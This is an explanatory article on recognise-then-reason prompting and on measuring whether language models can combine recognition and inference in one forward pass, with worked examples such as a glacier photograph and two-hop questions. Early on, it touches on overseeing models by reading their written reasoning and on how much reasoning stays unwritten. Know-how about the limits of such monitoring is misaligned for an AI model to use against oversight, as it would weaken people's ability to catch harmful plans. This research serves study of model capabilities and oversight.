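# Recognise-then-reason prompting as a test of what a language model can do in one pass

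## What the test is and what counts as one pass

Recognise-then-reason prompting has a language model answer a question in two steps. The model first writes down what it recognises, then works out what follows from it. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and a prompt is the text or image a user gives them. Researchers use the method both to get better answers and as a test. If a model does better in two steps than when it has to answer at once, they often conclude that it cannot do both steps in one go.

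An experimenter shows a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) an uncaptioned photograph of the Perito Moreno glacier, asks which country it is in, and allows only a country name as the reply. In a new conversation with the same photograph, the experimenter first asks "What is this?" and, after the model names the glacier, asks "Which country is that in?" Suppose the model gets the country wrong in the first conversation but correctly answers Argentina in the second. It can evidently identify the glacier, and it has evidently stored the fact that the glacier is in Argentina, but it did not combine the two when it had to answer immediately. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) use this glacier in *Too Late to Recall* to illustrate a failure that they then trace inside several models.

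The two-step gain on a set of such questions is the model's accuracy with the two-step prompt minus its accuracy when it answers immediately. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right in two steps and 45 right when answering immediately has a gain of 15 percentage points.

People care about this number for different reasons. People who oversee AI systems by reading their written reasoning want to know how much a model can reason without writing. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) argue in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that if models struggle to combine even two facts silently, then the much longer reasoning behind a seriously harmful act may also have to be written down, where someone could catch it. Benchmark designers want to know why models fail. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split visual puzzles into a describing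 stage and a solving stage, and concluded that models lose most of their points by misperceiving the pictures.

### Tokens, layers and passes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vision-language model also turns images into visual tokens; the LLaVA models that Venhoff and colleagues studied make 575 from each image. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and the model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at each position, first using information from other positions and then through a separate calculation on that list alone. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* describes a small model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that has 22 distinct layers.

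A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields one next token. The model adds that token to the input and runs again, so a reply of fifty tokens takes fifty passes. A direct answer is one the model gives with no written reasoning before it. Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Balesni and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A direct answer is "Yoko Ono", while a chain of thought mentions John Lennon before giving the same answer.

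That mention can matter a great deal because of how a model computes. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out that a model does a lot of work in parallel during a pass but only a limited amount in sequence, where each operation needs the result of the one before. They put an upper limit on the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can run between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limit is 4,490 operations in the 1B version and 11,662 in the 27B version. These limits are large, but the operations sit in a fixed stack of layers, and information only moves up the stack within a pass. To carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write it as a token and begin another pass.

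So the two lookups can come in the wrong order. In an example from Balesni and colleagues, the fact about who performed "Imagine" sits around the 20th layer and the fact about Lennon's wife around the 10th. By the time the model has identified Lennon, the layers that could have supplied Yoko Ono have already run. If the model writes "John Lennon", the name enters the next pass at the first layer, and the model can then look up his wife.

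Two steps may still fit into one pass. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can carry out a fixed sequence of operations in a single pass. It argues that a model is likely to struggle with open-ended search, where the next step and the stopping point both depend on what has been found so far, because the number of layers does not grow with the difficulty of the question. Naming a glacier and then its country is a short sequence that can be fixed in advance. General theory therefore does not settle whether a given model can do both steps in one pass, so this has to be tested by experiment.

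### Recognition and inference

The recognition step establishes which fact is present, in the input or in the model's memory. The inference step draws a conclusion from that fact. Researchers who work with images make much the same distinction. Wang, Huang and colleagues define perception as recognising meaningful objects in raw visual input, and reasoning as finding patterns among the recognised objects. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) applies a similar distinction to single sentences in a model's written reasoning. It classifies "There is a red car on the left" as observing and "Therefore it is a traffic sign" as deducing, because the second sentence relies on earlier sentences and not on a new look at the picture.

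The test can use audio or text as well as images. In a recording, a speaker may mention being born in the year the Berlin Wall fell, and a model has to make out those words before it can work out the speaker's age. In a passage of text, the thing to recognise may be a flaw. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment with faulty problems, some of which contradict basic facts about the world, such as physical limits. When the prompt only presented the problem, GPT-4 was the only model to exceed 30%. A second prompt asked directly whether the question contained a mistake. From the comparison, the paper concludes that models may be able to recognise such faults but not use that ability when solving the problem.

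The fact can also come from memory alone. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives the example "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to retrieve 86 before it can get to radon. This is a two-hop question, meaning the model must find one fact before it can look up a second. The unnamed item in the middle (86 here, John Lennon above) is the bridge entity. Combining the two facts internally, without writing the bridge entity, is usually called latent reasoning.

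The boundary between recognition and inference is less sharp than these examples suggest. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines knowledge retrieval as identifying or recalling information with little or no transformation, and reasoning as deriving information through intermediate operations such as calculation or comparison. By that standard, knowing that the Perito Moreno glacier is in Argentina is retrieval, just as naming the glacier is. It serves as the inference step in the test only because it needs the result of the recognition step as its input. The paper treats retrieval and reasoning as two ends of a continuum, which seems sensible.

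Greenblatt gives a borderline example: "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" The question has two hops if the model must first identify the 17th president as Andrew Johnson and then recall his birthday. But writers refer to presidents by number so often that a model may treat "17th US president" as another name for Johnson, in which case the question has one hop. The wording alone doesn't determine the number of hops, because that depends on which phrases the model met most often in training. Greenblatt tried to keep such questions out of the dataset.

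### Three meanings of "one pass"

Writers use "one pass" in at least three senses, and evidence for a claim in one sense often gives very little support to claims in the others.

In the strictest sense, one pass is the single forward pass that produces the first token of the answer. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (September 2026) came close to testing this. Subramani instructed the model to "Emit the final answer on your very first token", and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens on every sample. One question asked for the surname of the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used for sake. GPT-6 Astra got it right 20 times out of 20, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A failure like Sol's supports a claim about what one model's layers can do between the end of the question and the start of the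 answer. The first token must still be enough to identify the answer. If a model splits country names into pieces and begins with "Ar", the answer could still be Argentina or Armenia.

The amount of serial work a model can do in one pass varies between models. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that among models with downloadable weights, the possible serial work between written tokens mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Some newer designs, called looped transformers, run the same layers several times before producing a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer runs per token. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra also loops, and OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping. Sheffield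 and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Subramani leans towards looping as an explanation for Astra's jump. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops but attributes the model's general strength mainly to better training. A looped run can still reasonably count as one pass because it produces one token, but findings about ordinary models may not apply to looped ones.

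An experimenter can also give a model more room without adding a pass. Greenblatt placed filler tokens, in this case a count from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. With them, Gemini 3 Pro went from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions. The filler is part of the input and contains no intermediate result, so the model still has a single pass before its first answer token, only with more positions to work at in parallel. (This model does not let users switch its reasoning off. Greenblatt had to discourage reasoning through the prompt and marked any response that returned some as wrong.)

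In a looser sense, "one pass" means a direct answer, with no intermediate result written down. Venhoff and colleagues use this sense. Their prompt demands one to five words in a fixed data format and no other text, so the model writes some brackets and a field label before it gets to the country. Each of those tokens takes a pass, but none of them contains the name "Perito Moreno", so the test still bears on latent reasoning. A failure suggests that the model needs to write the recognised fact down before it can use it. This sense matters more than the exact number of passes to someone who wants to know whether written reasoning shows everything a model relies on. The experimenter has to make sure that the model wrote no hidden reasoning. As Raschka notes, OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since o1, its first reasoning model, so without a count of the reasoning tokens,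 a reply that shows no reasoning is weak evidence that the model wrote none.

In the loosest sense, one pass is one request and one response, in which the model may reason at any length. The "one-stage" condition of Wang, Huang and colleagues is one pass in this sense. The model gets the whole puzzle at once, and its output contains reasoning, which the researchers read by hand to see where it went wrong. In their two-stage condition, a separate request produces a description of each image on its own, and the solving stage receives these descriptions along with the images. Because the model can write intermediate results in both conditions, a gain from the second supports the claim that one request does not elicit the model's best performance, perhaps because the model does not examine each image carefully enough unprompted, but it is not evidence about forward passes.

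The same problem arises in the other direction, where people miss it more easily. If a two-step prompt beats the direct answer by 15 points, we still can't conclude anything about what a single call can do, because a model that is allowed to reason can write "this is the Perito Moreno glacier" unprompted and then go on to Argentina. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) uses one standing instruction to make a model alternate blocks of recognition and thinking within a single response, which is recognise-then-reason prompting in one call.

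*From Perception to Cognition* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "single-pass" in another sense, for models that encode an image once, at the start, and never go back to it. Such a model could write pages of reasoning and still be single-pass in this sense.

### The argument in its bare form

With these meanings distinguished, we can set out the claim the test is supposed to establish as a short argument, where A is the recognition step and B is the inference step.

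1. The model can do A alone.
2. The model can do B alone.
3. The model fails when it has to do A and B together.
4. Therefore the model cannot execute A and B jointly.

In the glacier example, A is naming the glacier from the photograph, and B is giving the country of the Perito Moreno glacier when the question names it. The failure is giving the wrong country in the direct answer. The compositionality gap is the share of questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers both component questions correctly. "Jointly" in the conclusion must mean the same as "together" in the third premise, so if the experimenter tested direct answers, the conclusion is about direct answers.

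The argument is attractive, and some researchers draw strong conclusions from comparisons of this type. Wang, Huang and colleagues write that when the same model does both of their stages, any improvement "can be attributed solely to the mitigation of the perception bottleneck". *SPARC* (2026) uses a two-step prompt in which a model first finds the relevant region of an image and then answers from it, and describes this as "effectively activating separate functional circuits". That is a claim about the inside of the model, but comparing two prompts only produces two accuracy figures. Finding out which circuits were active would take another kind of experiment.

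It is also a mistake to infer that a model cannot do something from evidence that it did not. Someone who had tried the physicist question only on Sol might have decided that language models can't answer such questions in one pass, but Astra then answered it correctly every time. At most, the argument supports a conclusion about a particular model under a particular prompt. Balesni and colleagues warn of spurious failures, which come from artificial set-ups unlike the way developers train leading models, and of spurious successes, where a model has memorised the answer to the whole question without combining any facts.

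Even for one model and one prompt, the conclusion follows only if the first two premises hold for the same questions as the third. If a model names 80% of the landmarks in a set and knows the country for 80% of them, and the errors are independent, it will get only about 64% of the combined questions right even if it makes no mistakes in combining the two steps.

Some of the gain may also come from extra computation. A model that writes "Perito Moreno glacier" before it answers has run several more forward passes than one that answers at once, and the additional processing may help regardless of what the words mean. Accuracy rose with Greenblatt's filler tokens even though they contained no information about the question.

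Alternatively, the two-step prompt may just be clearer. Venhoff and colleagues found that one model, shown a photograph of the Grand Palace Hotel with a European Union flag on the building, took the European Union to be the subject. If asked where "the entity in the image" is, that model may well answer about the wrong thing. A prompt that first makes it name the hotel settles what the question is about, but a direct prompt that includes the word "hotel" might do the same.

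## Choosing questions whose two steps can be checked separately

The argument at the end of the last section only works if the model can do recognition and inference separately on the same questions where it fails to do them together, so each item needs three versions. For the glacier, the recognition question is "What is this?" with the photograph, the inference question is "Which country is the Perito Moreno glacier in?" without it, and the combined question shows the photograph and asks for the country. The experimenter asks the first two in separate conversations and marks them before asking the combined question. If the model gets both right, its combined answer can show something about its ability to combine the steps. If it gets either wrong, a wrong combined answer may only mean that the model didn't know something, so the experimenter drops the item or flags it.

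*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 260 text items written this way. One combined question lists a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and asks how many items belong in a cabinet for electrical equipment. The recognition question leaves out the quantities and asks which tools go in the cabinet. The inference question names the drill, the cords and the blower as the tools to store and asks how many items that is. Picking out the electrical tools takes common sense and counting them takes arithmetic, and a model can pass or fail each step separately.

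The component questions have to test exactly what the combined question needs. If the marker accepts "a glacier" as the answer to "What is this?", the item passes, but nobody can get from "a glacier" to Argentina, so the model's failure on the combined question will look like a failure to combine. The accepted answer should include every detail that the inference question supplies. The component and combined questions should also have the same rules for answering. If a model can reason at length about each component but must answer the combined question immediately, the comparison mixes the difficulty of combining with the loss of written reasoning.

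The reference answer also has to follow from the input, or a model can reason correctly and still be marked wrong. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, drew 1,300 questions from three established collections of multi-hop questions with supporting passages. Two people independently checked whether the passages supported the reference answer and no other. About two thirds of the questions (866) passed.

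### How large the gap is in newer models

Press and colleagues described the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing models of the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured it again on newer models in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, using four tasks with 100 questions each. The tasks were to go from a park to the capital of its country, from a book to its author's year of birth, from an English word to the Spanish for its opposite, and from a number to twice the sum of that number and 100. Among the questions where a model got each hop right, they counted the share where it got the combined answer wrong.

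| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 405B | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 comparisons are each between a small and a large model of the same family (1B means a billion parameters, the values a model learns in training). Increasing size narrowed the gap less and less, and not at all between the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering. Their smaller gaps are more like a gain from working in two steps than an improvement in what a model can do in one pass, although their training also differs from that of the models they are compared with.

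Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts contained ten solved examples and no statement of the task, so a model had to infer from the examples that it should go from a park to a capital. Some of the gap may come from models that failed to infer this. But the gap also appears when the question is in plain words. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test of three small models (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) on 20 two-hop chains. Each model got at least 19 of the 20 questions right at each hop, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. Their typical mistake was to answer with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. Wrong answers are worth recording, because a model that replies "Denmark" has probably done the recognition step and failed at something later. Rewording the combined questions raised one model's score from 12 to 14, so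 an experimenter who tries a single wording will misjudge some items.

Papers don't all use the same denominator for the gap. If a model gets both steps right separately on 72 of 100 questions, and gets 12 of those 72 wrong when it has to combine the steps, the gap is 12% of all the questions or 17% of the 72. Khandelwal and Pavlick report the gap as a share of the questions whose steps the model had solved separately. Alazraki and colleagues subtract accuracy on the combined questions from the share of questions with both steps right, which gives a smaller number for the same behaviour.

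### What separate errors would produce anyway

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, recognising the fact on 90 and drawing the right conclusion from a supplied fact on 80. If the errors are independent, we should expect it to get both steps right on 72 questions, only recognition on 18, only inference on 8, and neither on 2. So a model that combines the two steps perfectly should score 72 on the combined questions. If it scores 60, there are 12 missing answers to explain. Comparing 60 with the 80 for inference alone would overstate the gap as 20.

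Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, used this baseline to define a gap, which is the accuracy on combined questions minus the product of the two separate accuracies. They chained pairs of school mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. Most of the models they tested scored below the product, even though the models could write out their working.

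It's reasonable to assume that errors are independent for two unrelated mathematics problems, but less so for recognition followed by inference, because a famous glacier is easier to recognise and its country is also better known. Errors in the two steps will then tend to fall on the same questions. With separate accuracies of 90% and 80%, both steps could be right on anywhere from 70% to 80% of questions, so it's better to count those questions than to multiply the accuracies.

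On the 180 AgentCoMa test questions, Llama 3.3 70B got 169 right at the first step and 173 at the second. Multiplying the two accuracies predicts about 162 questions with both steps right, and the actual number was 162. The model got 132 of the combined questions right, which is 30 fewer than predicted and 48 fewer than a perfect score. We can't tell from these totals how many of the 162 it failed, because some of the 132 may be questions where it had missed a step. The number could be anywhere from 30 to 48, so there is good reason to keep results for each item. The model was also allowed to write out its reasoning, so the shortfall is not evidence about direct answers.

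A right answer to the combined question does not require right answers to both components. Human volunteers in the same study got 82.8% of the combined questions right, but only 78.9% of the questions had both components right, though different people answered the components and the combined version of each item. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that language models answered both sub-questions correctly but missed the two-hop question in up to 18% of cases, and that they also got some two-hop questions right without answering the sub-questions correctly. The second kind of item is worth recording with a flag, since it may indicate a badly worded component or a shortcut.

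### What changes when only solved items remain

Suppose the experimenter keeps only the 72 questions for which the model got both steps right when tested separately. A model that combines the steps perfectly should then score 72, so a score of 60 means that it failed on 17% of the questions it should have got right. This comparison is cleaner than using the product, but it assumes that a model which got a step right once will get it right again inside the combined question.

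That assumption can fail badly. If all 100 questions are equally hard, and on any attempt the model has a 90% chance at recognition and an 80% chance at inference, the 72 questions that pass the screen do so by luck. On a fresh attempt, the model would get both steps right 72% of the time, or on about 52 of the 72, even if it had no difficulty combining them. The true baseline for a screened set therefore lies between 72% and 100%, depending on how much of the model's success was luck.

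Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, narrowed that range by screening twice. Their questions concern dates and the order of events, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. A model had to answer each component question correctly, and also answer several reworded questions about each underlying fact consistently and correctly. The second requirement removed 15% to 44% of the items that had passed the first, and lowered the measured rate of failure to combine by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Some of the failures to combine found after an ordinary screen are therefore due to unsteady knowledge of the facts.

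The stricter screen leaves few questions. Yu and colleagues began with 390, but only 17, 25 and 19 two-fact questions passed the screen for three of their models, which failed on 0, 3 and 9 of them respectively. The difference between 0 of 17 and 9 of 19 is unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences would not be detectable in samples of this size. Screening also favours easy, well-known facts, so the result may not apply to obscure ones.

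The same arithmetic matters more when there are more steps. In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 449 problems from university courses, mostly in science and engineering, and divided the reference solutions into single steps. They then tested Gemini 3 Flash on each step of the problems it had failed, giving it the problem, the earlier steps with their answers, and the question for that step. It got about 80% to 90% of the steps right. They concluded that a lack of ability at single steps was not the main reason for failure on whole problems.

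But the solutions average about 11 steps. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time will get 11 in a row right about 17% of the time, and at 90% about 31%. It should therefore fail most of these problems even if it links the steps perfectly. This estimate is rough, since a model can catch its own mistake or reach the answer by a shorter route. But it fits another of their results, that supplying the answers to intermediate steps helped consistently more than supplying only the questions. The model seems to fail because it gets some intermediate values wrong.

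### Answers that bypass the recognition step

A model can also get the combined question right without combining the two steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, and a model that has often seen her name near "United States" may answer by association. Or it may ignore her name and guess the United States because so many questions about countries have that answer. Such questions raise the accuracy of direct answers, so they make both the compositionality gap and the two-step gain look smaller than they are.

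Shortcuts are easy to miss when writing items. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's chains goes from Mount Rainier National Park to the United States to Washington, D.C., but the park is in the state of Washington. Another goes from the Toyota Alphard, a car, to the company that makes it and then to the location of its headquarters. The answer to both hops is "Toyota", so a model that stopped at the bridge entity would be marked correct.

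To prevent answers by association, Yang and colleagues started from pairs of facts that writers seldom mention together. They then discarded every item whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document in a collection of 4.8 billion, which cut about 100,000 items to 7,232. To catch guessing, they also asked the model two stripped versions of each question, one with "the person" in place of the name and one with no mention of the birth. They left out any item where the model answered both the full question and either stripped version correctly. With these precautions, average measured success at combining the facts was about a third of that on a similar set without them.

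They also checked the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used. For 85% of them, the person and the answer appeared together in at least one document in a single public collection of training text. One shared document is weak evidence that a model memorised the link, so these questions are suspect but not necessarily memorised. Still, the 2022 measurement may well have underestimated the gap.

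This filtering changes the mix of questions. By Yang and colleagues' counts, about 96% of the surviving items have a year as the bridge entity. Their best models combined the facts over 80% of the time when the bridge was a country but only about 6% when it was a year, so the best model's overall figure of about 8% mostly reflects its performance on year questions. Reports on heavily screened items should therefore give results by type of bridge as well as the total. Screening also leaves each model with its own set of solved items, so Yang and colleagues compared models only on questions where all of them knew both facts.

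To keep models from answering by association, Greenblatt's n-hop dataset joins facts that have no natural connection. A typical question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The atomic number is 37, so the year is 1937, and hardly any text will mention rubidium alongside that year's laureate. Each question template allows many different answers, so a model that always gave the most common one would score under 5%. Greenblatt applied the same rule to the intermediate values. The dataset also leaves out near-names for a bridge entity, such as "17th US president", and years in which a prize had several winners. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right. If its errors on the two hops were independent, it would get more than 99% of the two-hop questions right, so errors on single hops explain almost none of its failures.

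These questions are unlike anything people normally ask, and they are not very varied. Even under these rules, accuracy depends heavily on which facts are used. When Greenblatt restricted the two-hop questions to better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly.

With images, the simplest check for shortcuts is to remove the picture. Gao and colleagues excluded problems if a model could solve them, or answer every intermediate question, without the image. Questions about landmarks need one more check, because a model might guess Argentina from the surrounding mountains without identifying the glacier. Covering the glacier and leaving the rest of the photograph would serve the same purpose as Yang and colleagues' stripped questions.

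### Noticing a fact without being asked for it

Passing the recognition question shows that a model can find a fact when asked for it, but in practice people often want a model to notice something nobody has mentioned. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested this with 223 tasks from professional work. In one, the model has to draft a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer. The file mentions that he once sued an employer for wrongful termination and that he alone runs three critical systems, but nothing marks these details as important. An experienced manager would see that the plan may end up as evidence in court, and would avoid goals that depend on colleagues' cooperation because the engineer could blame the colleagues if he failed. Every leading model wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

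The best of the 16 models Maloo tested, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 27.9% of the tasks. Maloo writes that the same models explain the relevant ideas correctly when asked about them directly. The pass rate probably overstates the trouble models have noticing which ideas are relevant, since a model had to meet all of about five mandatory criteria to pass a task. A model with an independent 78% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only about 29% of tasks.

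KWBench's prompts contain no hints about the type of problem, because a hint such as "consider adversarial dynamics" would let the model follow an instruction instead of recognising the problem itself. The recognition question in a two-step test is the same kind of hint, because it picks out the fact that matters from the many in a photograph or file. Asking "Does anything in this file suggest that he might sue?" gives away most of the engineer task. Even "What is this?" reveals that the identity of the main subject matters, rather than the weather or the people in the foreground.

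How much the recognition question helps the model depends on the combined question. "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" already specifies which fact to find first, so the recognition question adds little, and a right answer to it is fair evidence that the model can do the first step. The request for a performance plan doesn't tell the model to consider lawsuits. A model that answers the lawsuit question correctly and then writes a bad plan may not have considered lawsuits while writing it. In that case, the model did not fail to combine two facts, because it was using only one of them.

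An experimenter can separate these cases by adding the pointer to the combined question, for example by asking for a plan that would stand up in court, without asking the model to first write down what it found. If the model now succeeds, it originally failed because it didn't notice the problem. Maloo notes that KWBench did not include this comparison, so we can't tell from its results whether the models failed to notice the problem or would have failed to solve it anyway.

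## Writing the prompts for each condition

After screening the questions, the experimenter asks the combined question in several ways and compares the scores. If one prompt includes worked examples or a hint about what to look for and another doesn't, this will account for part of the difference in scores. The final question, the answer format and the marking rule should therefore be the same in every condition. Six conditions cover most of what researchers have tried, and the photograph of the Perito Moreno glacier can illustrate all of them.

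### Six ways to ask about one photograph

The direct-answer condition is the baseline. The model gets the photograph and the prompt "Which country is this in? Reply with the country's name and nothing else."

For free chain of thought, the prompt is "Which country is this in? Think it through in writing, then give the country's name on the last line." The model chooses what to write, so it may name the glacier first, or it may compare the ice and the trees with places it knows. If it does better than with the direct answer, writing helped, but not necessarily by separating recognition from inference. Gekhman and Herzig (2026), in *Thinking to recall*, report that written reasoning helps models recall simple facts even when the question has no steps to separate. They attribute this to the extra tokens, which give the model room for more computation, and to the related facts it writes, which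 make the right one easier to recall. A model may therefore also gain from free chain of thought on "Which country is the Perito Moreno glacier in?", where the recognition is already done, so it's worth testing that question too.

The one-response two-step prompt sets the order in which the model writes: "First write down what the photograph shows. Then work out from that which country it is in. Give the country's name on the last line." Comparing the results with those from free chain of thought shows the effect of prescribing the order. This effect will be small if the model already names the glacier without being told to.

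*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* gets its alternating blocks from a detailed prompt of this kind. The model must use the recognition blocks "exclusively" to extract information, quoting the exact text and data it relies on, and the thinking blocks to plan and draw conclusions. In the paper's example, which asks for the cost limit in a contract renewal, the model thinks about where in the document to look, quotes the relevant passage, decides to check the rest, and records that it found no other figure. Alternating makes sense for a long document, but a test is easier to interpret if recognition comes first, because a model that starts by reasoning can settle on an answer and then describe the picture to match it. The paper's prompt also lowered a 7B model's scores on eight of nine benchmarks, which the paper attributes to the unfamiliar format, so a poor result in this condition doesn't necessarily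 mean that separating the steps is useless.

A shorter variant leaves the inference unwritten: "Write down what the photograph shows, then immediately give the country's name." This is the best match for the direct-answer prompt because the model writes the recognised fact but no reasoning. In *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and Chen (2026) trained models to choose between three formats: perception, reasoning and an answer; perception and an answer; or an answer alone. They estimate that Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, could have answered 36.7% of 1,000 sampled questions correctly without the reasoning part, and 32.1% with the answer alone. Questions that a model can already answer directly can't show a two-step gain, so a benchmark with many of them will make the average gain look small.

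In the condition with two calls and the input kept, the first call shows the photograph and asks "What does this photograph show?" The second call is a new conversation that shows the photograph again, adds "Here is a description of the photograph" followed by the text from the first call, and asks for the country. The second stage in the experiments by Wang, Huang and colleagues has this form. Unlike the one-response prompt, this design makes the model finish its description before it starts on the question, and lets the experimenter choose whether to reveal the question during the first call. Because the photograph is still there, the model can recover from a poor description, but it can also ignore the description. If the first call returns "a wall of ice beside a lake" and the model still answers Argentina, the answer must have come from the picture.

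In the condition with two calls and the input withheld, the first call is the same, but the second contains only the description and the question. This is a cascade, because the second stage receives only text. If accuracy falls when the photograph is removed, the description left out something needed to answer the question.

For the oracle facts condition, the experimenter supplies the correct fact: "This photograph shows the Perito Moreno glacier. Which country is it in? Reply with the country's name and nothing else." The difference between this condition and the two-call conditions measures how much the model loses through its own recognition errors. The comparison with the direct answer is even more useful, because the model writes no intermediate text in either condition, so a gain from oracle facts can't come from extra passes spent on writing. If the model can also name the glacier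 when asked, the gain suggests that it fails somewhere between recognising the glacier and looking up its country.

Oracle facts should be no more specific than a correct recognition would be. For example, "a glacier in Argentine Patagonia" is too specific because it contains the answer. For longer inputs, supplying only the relevant fact also reveals which fact matters, as the recognition question does, so it's better to list some irrelevant facts as well.

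### Prism and the withheld image

*Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for separating recognition from reasoning in vision-language models. The first call gives a vision-language model the image and asks it to describe the scene, the objects, their relationships and locations, and any text. The reply is limited to 512 tokens. The second call gives a language model the description and the question, but not the image, and opens by describing the model as "an excellent text-based reasoning expert".

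The experiments measured perception and reasoning separately by keeping one stage fixed and changing the other. When GPT-3.5 always did the reasoning, differences in score came from the descriptions. When the describer was fixed, switching to a better reasoner showed how much weaker reasoning had lowered the score. With GPT-4o writing the descriptions, replacing GPT-3.5 with Llama 3 70B as the reasoner raised accuracy from 54.7% to 59.3% on MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions that can't be answered without the image.

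One of their examples is a grid of numbers with one missing. MiniCPM-V-2, a model with about 3 billion parameters, answered 10 when it saw the grid and the question together. When it only had to describe the grid, it correctly listed 4, 5, 7, 10, 14, 19, 25 and 32. GPT-3.5 then noticed that the gaps grow by one each time and correctly answered 40. The pipeline succeeded, but this doesn't show whether MiniCPM-V-2 can read and reason in one pass, because a different model did the reasoning. A test of whether one model can combine the steps has to use that model for both.

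Qiao and colleagues ran that version with GPT-4o, which scored 61.0% on MMStar in two stages and 61.6% when it answered from the image. Putting the picture into words therefore lowered its average accuracy by only 0.6 points. The comparison depends on how they treated refusals, because a reasoner that can't see the image often declines to answer when the description lacks a needed detail. When they ranked describers, they counted a refusal as a failure of perception. When they compared the two-stage system with models that see the image, they replaced each refusal with a random choice. On four-option questions, the second rule adds about 2.5 points to the score of a model that refuses 10% of the time. Either rule is defensible, but researchers should report which one they used and apply it in every condition.

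When the image is withheld, a wrong answer doesn't always mean the description was inadequate. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* uses the same setup to grade a model's recognition blocks. A text-only model gets the question and the blocks, and the blocks count as sufficient if it answers correctly. For 979 items, the paper compared this result with the majority judgment of three people on whether the text was enough to work out the answer. The two judgments agreed on 86.3% of items. On 9.2%, people thought the text sufficient but the model failed, and on 4.5%, the model succeeded with text that people thought insufficient. Blaming every failure in this condition on recognition will therefore overstate recognition errors somewhat.

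### What the describer knows about the question

A model writes a question-blind description before it has seen the question, for example in response to "Describe this photograph in detail." A question-aware description comes from a prompt that reveals the question or hints at what the answer requires, such as "Describe this photograph in detail, and pay special attention to any landmark." The one-response two-step prompt always produces a question-aware description because the model sees the question from the start, so a question-blind description requires a separate first call.

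The case for a blind description is that it can't contain work done for the question and that it shows what the model picks out without help. But no description includes everything. A model may describe the colour of the ice and the clouds and never name the glacier, although it would have done so if asked. A direct answer doesn't have this problem, since in most prompts the model has access to the question while it processes the photograph. If the image comes before the question, however, the model processes the visual tokens first and only later positions have access to both. A question-aware description is therefore closer to the direct-answer condition it has to match.

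Qiao and colleagues tried a compromise in which a text-only model reads the question and writes a short note on what to look for. The describer gets this note but never the question. They told the text-only model not to repeat the question or the answer options in the note, or include any thinking about the answer. For a question about the value of the smallest bar in a chart, the describer gets a note to report the heights and values of all the bars, and the reasoner still has to find the smallest. For the glacier, a good note would be "the identity of the main landmark". "The country of the landmark" would make the describer do the inference step.

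All 15 models tested scored higher overall on MMStar with these notes, by 0.6 to 6.1 points. GPT-4o's score varied by only 1.3 points across six wordings of the question-blind instruction. Whether the describer knows what to look for seems to matter more than how a general request is worded.

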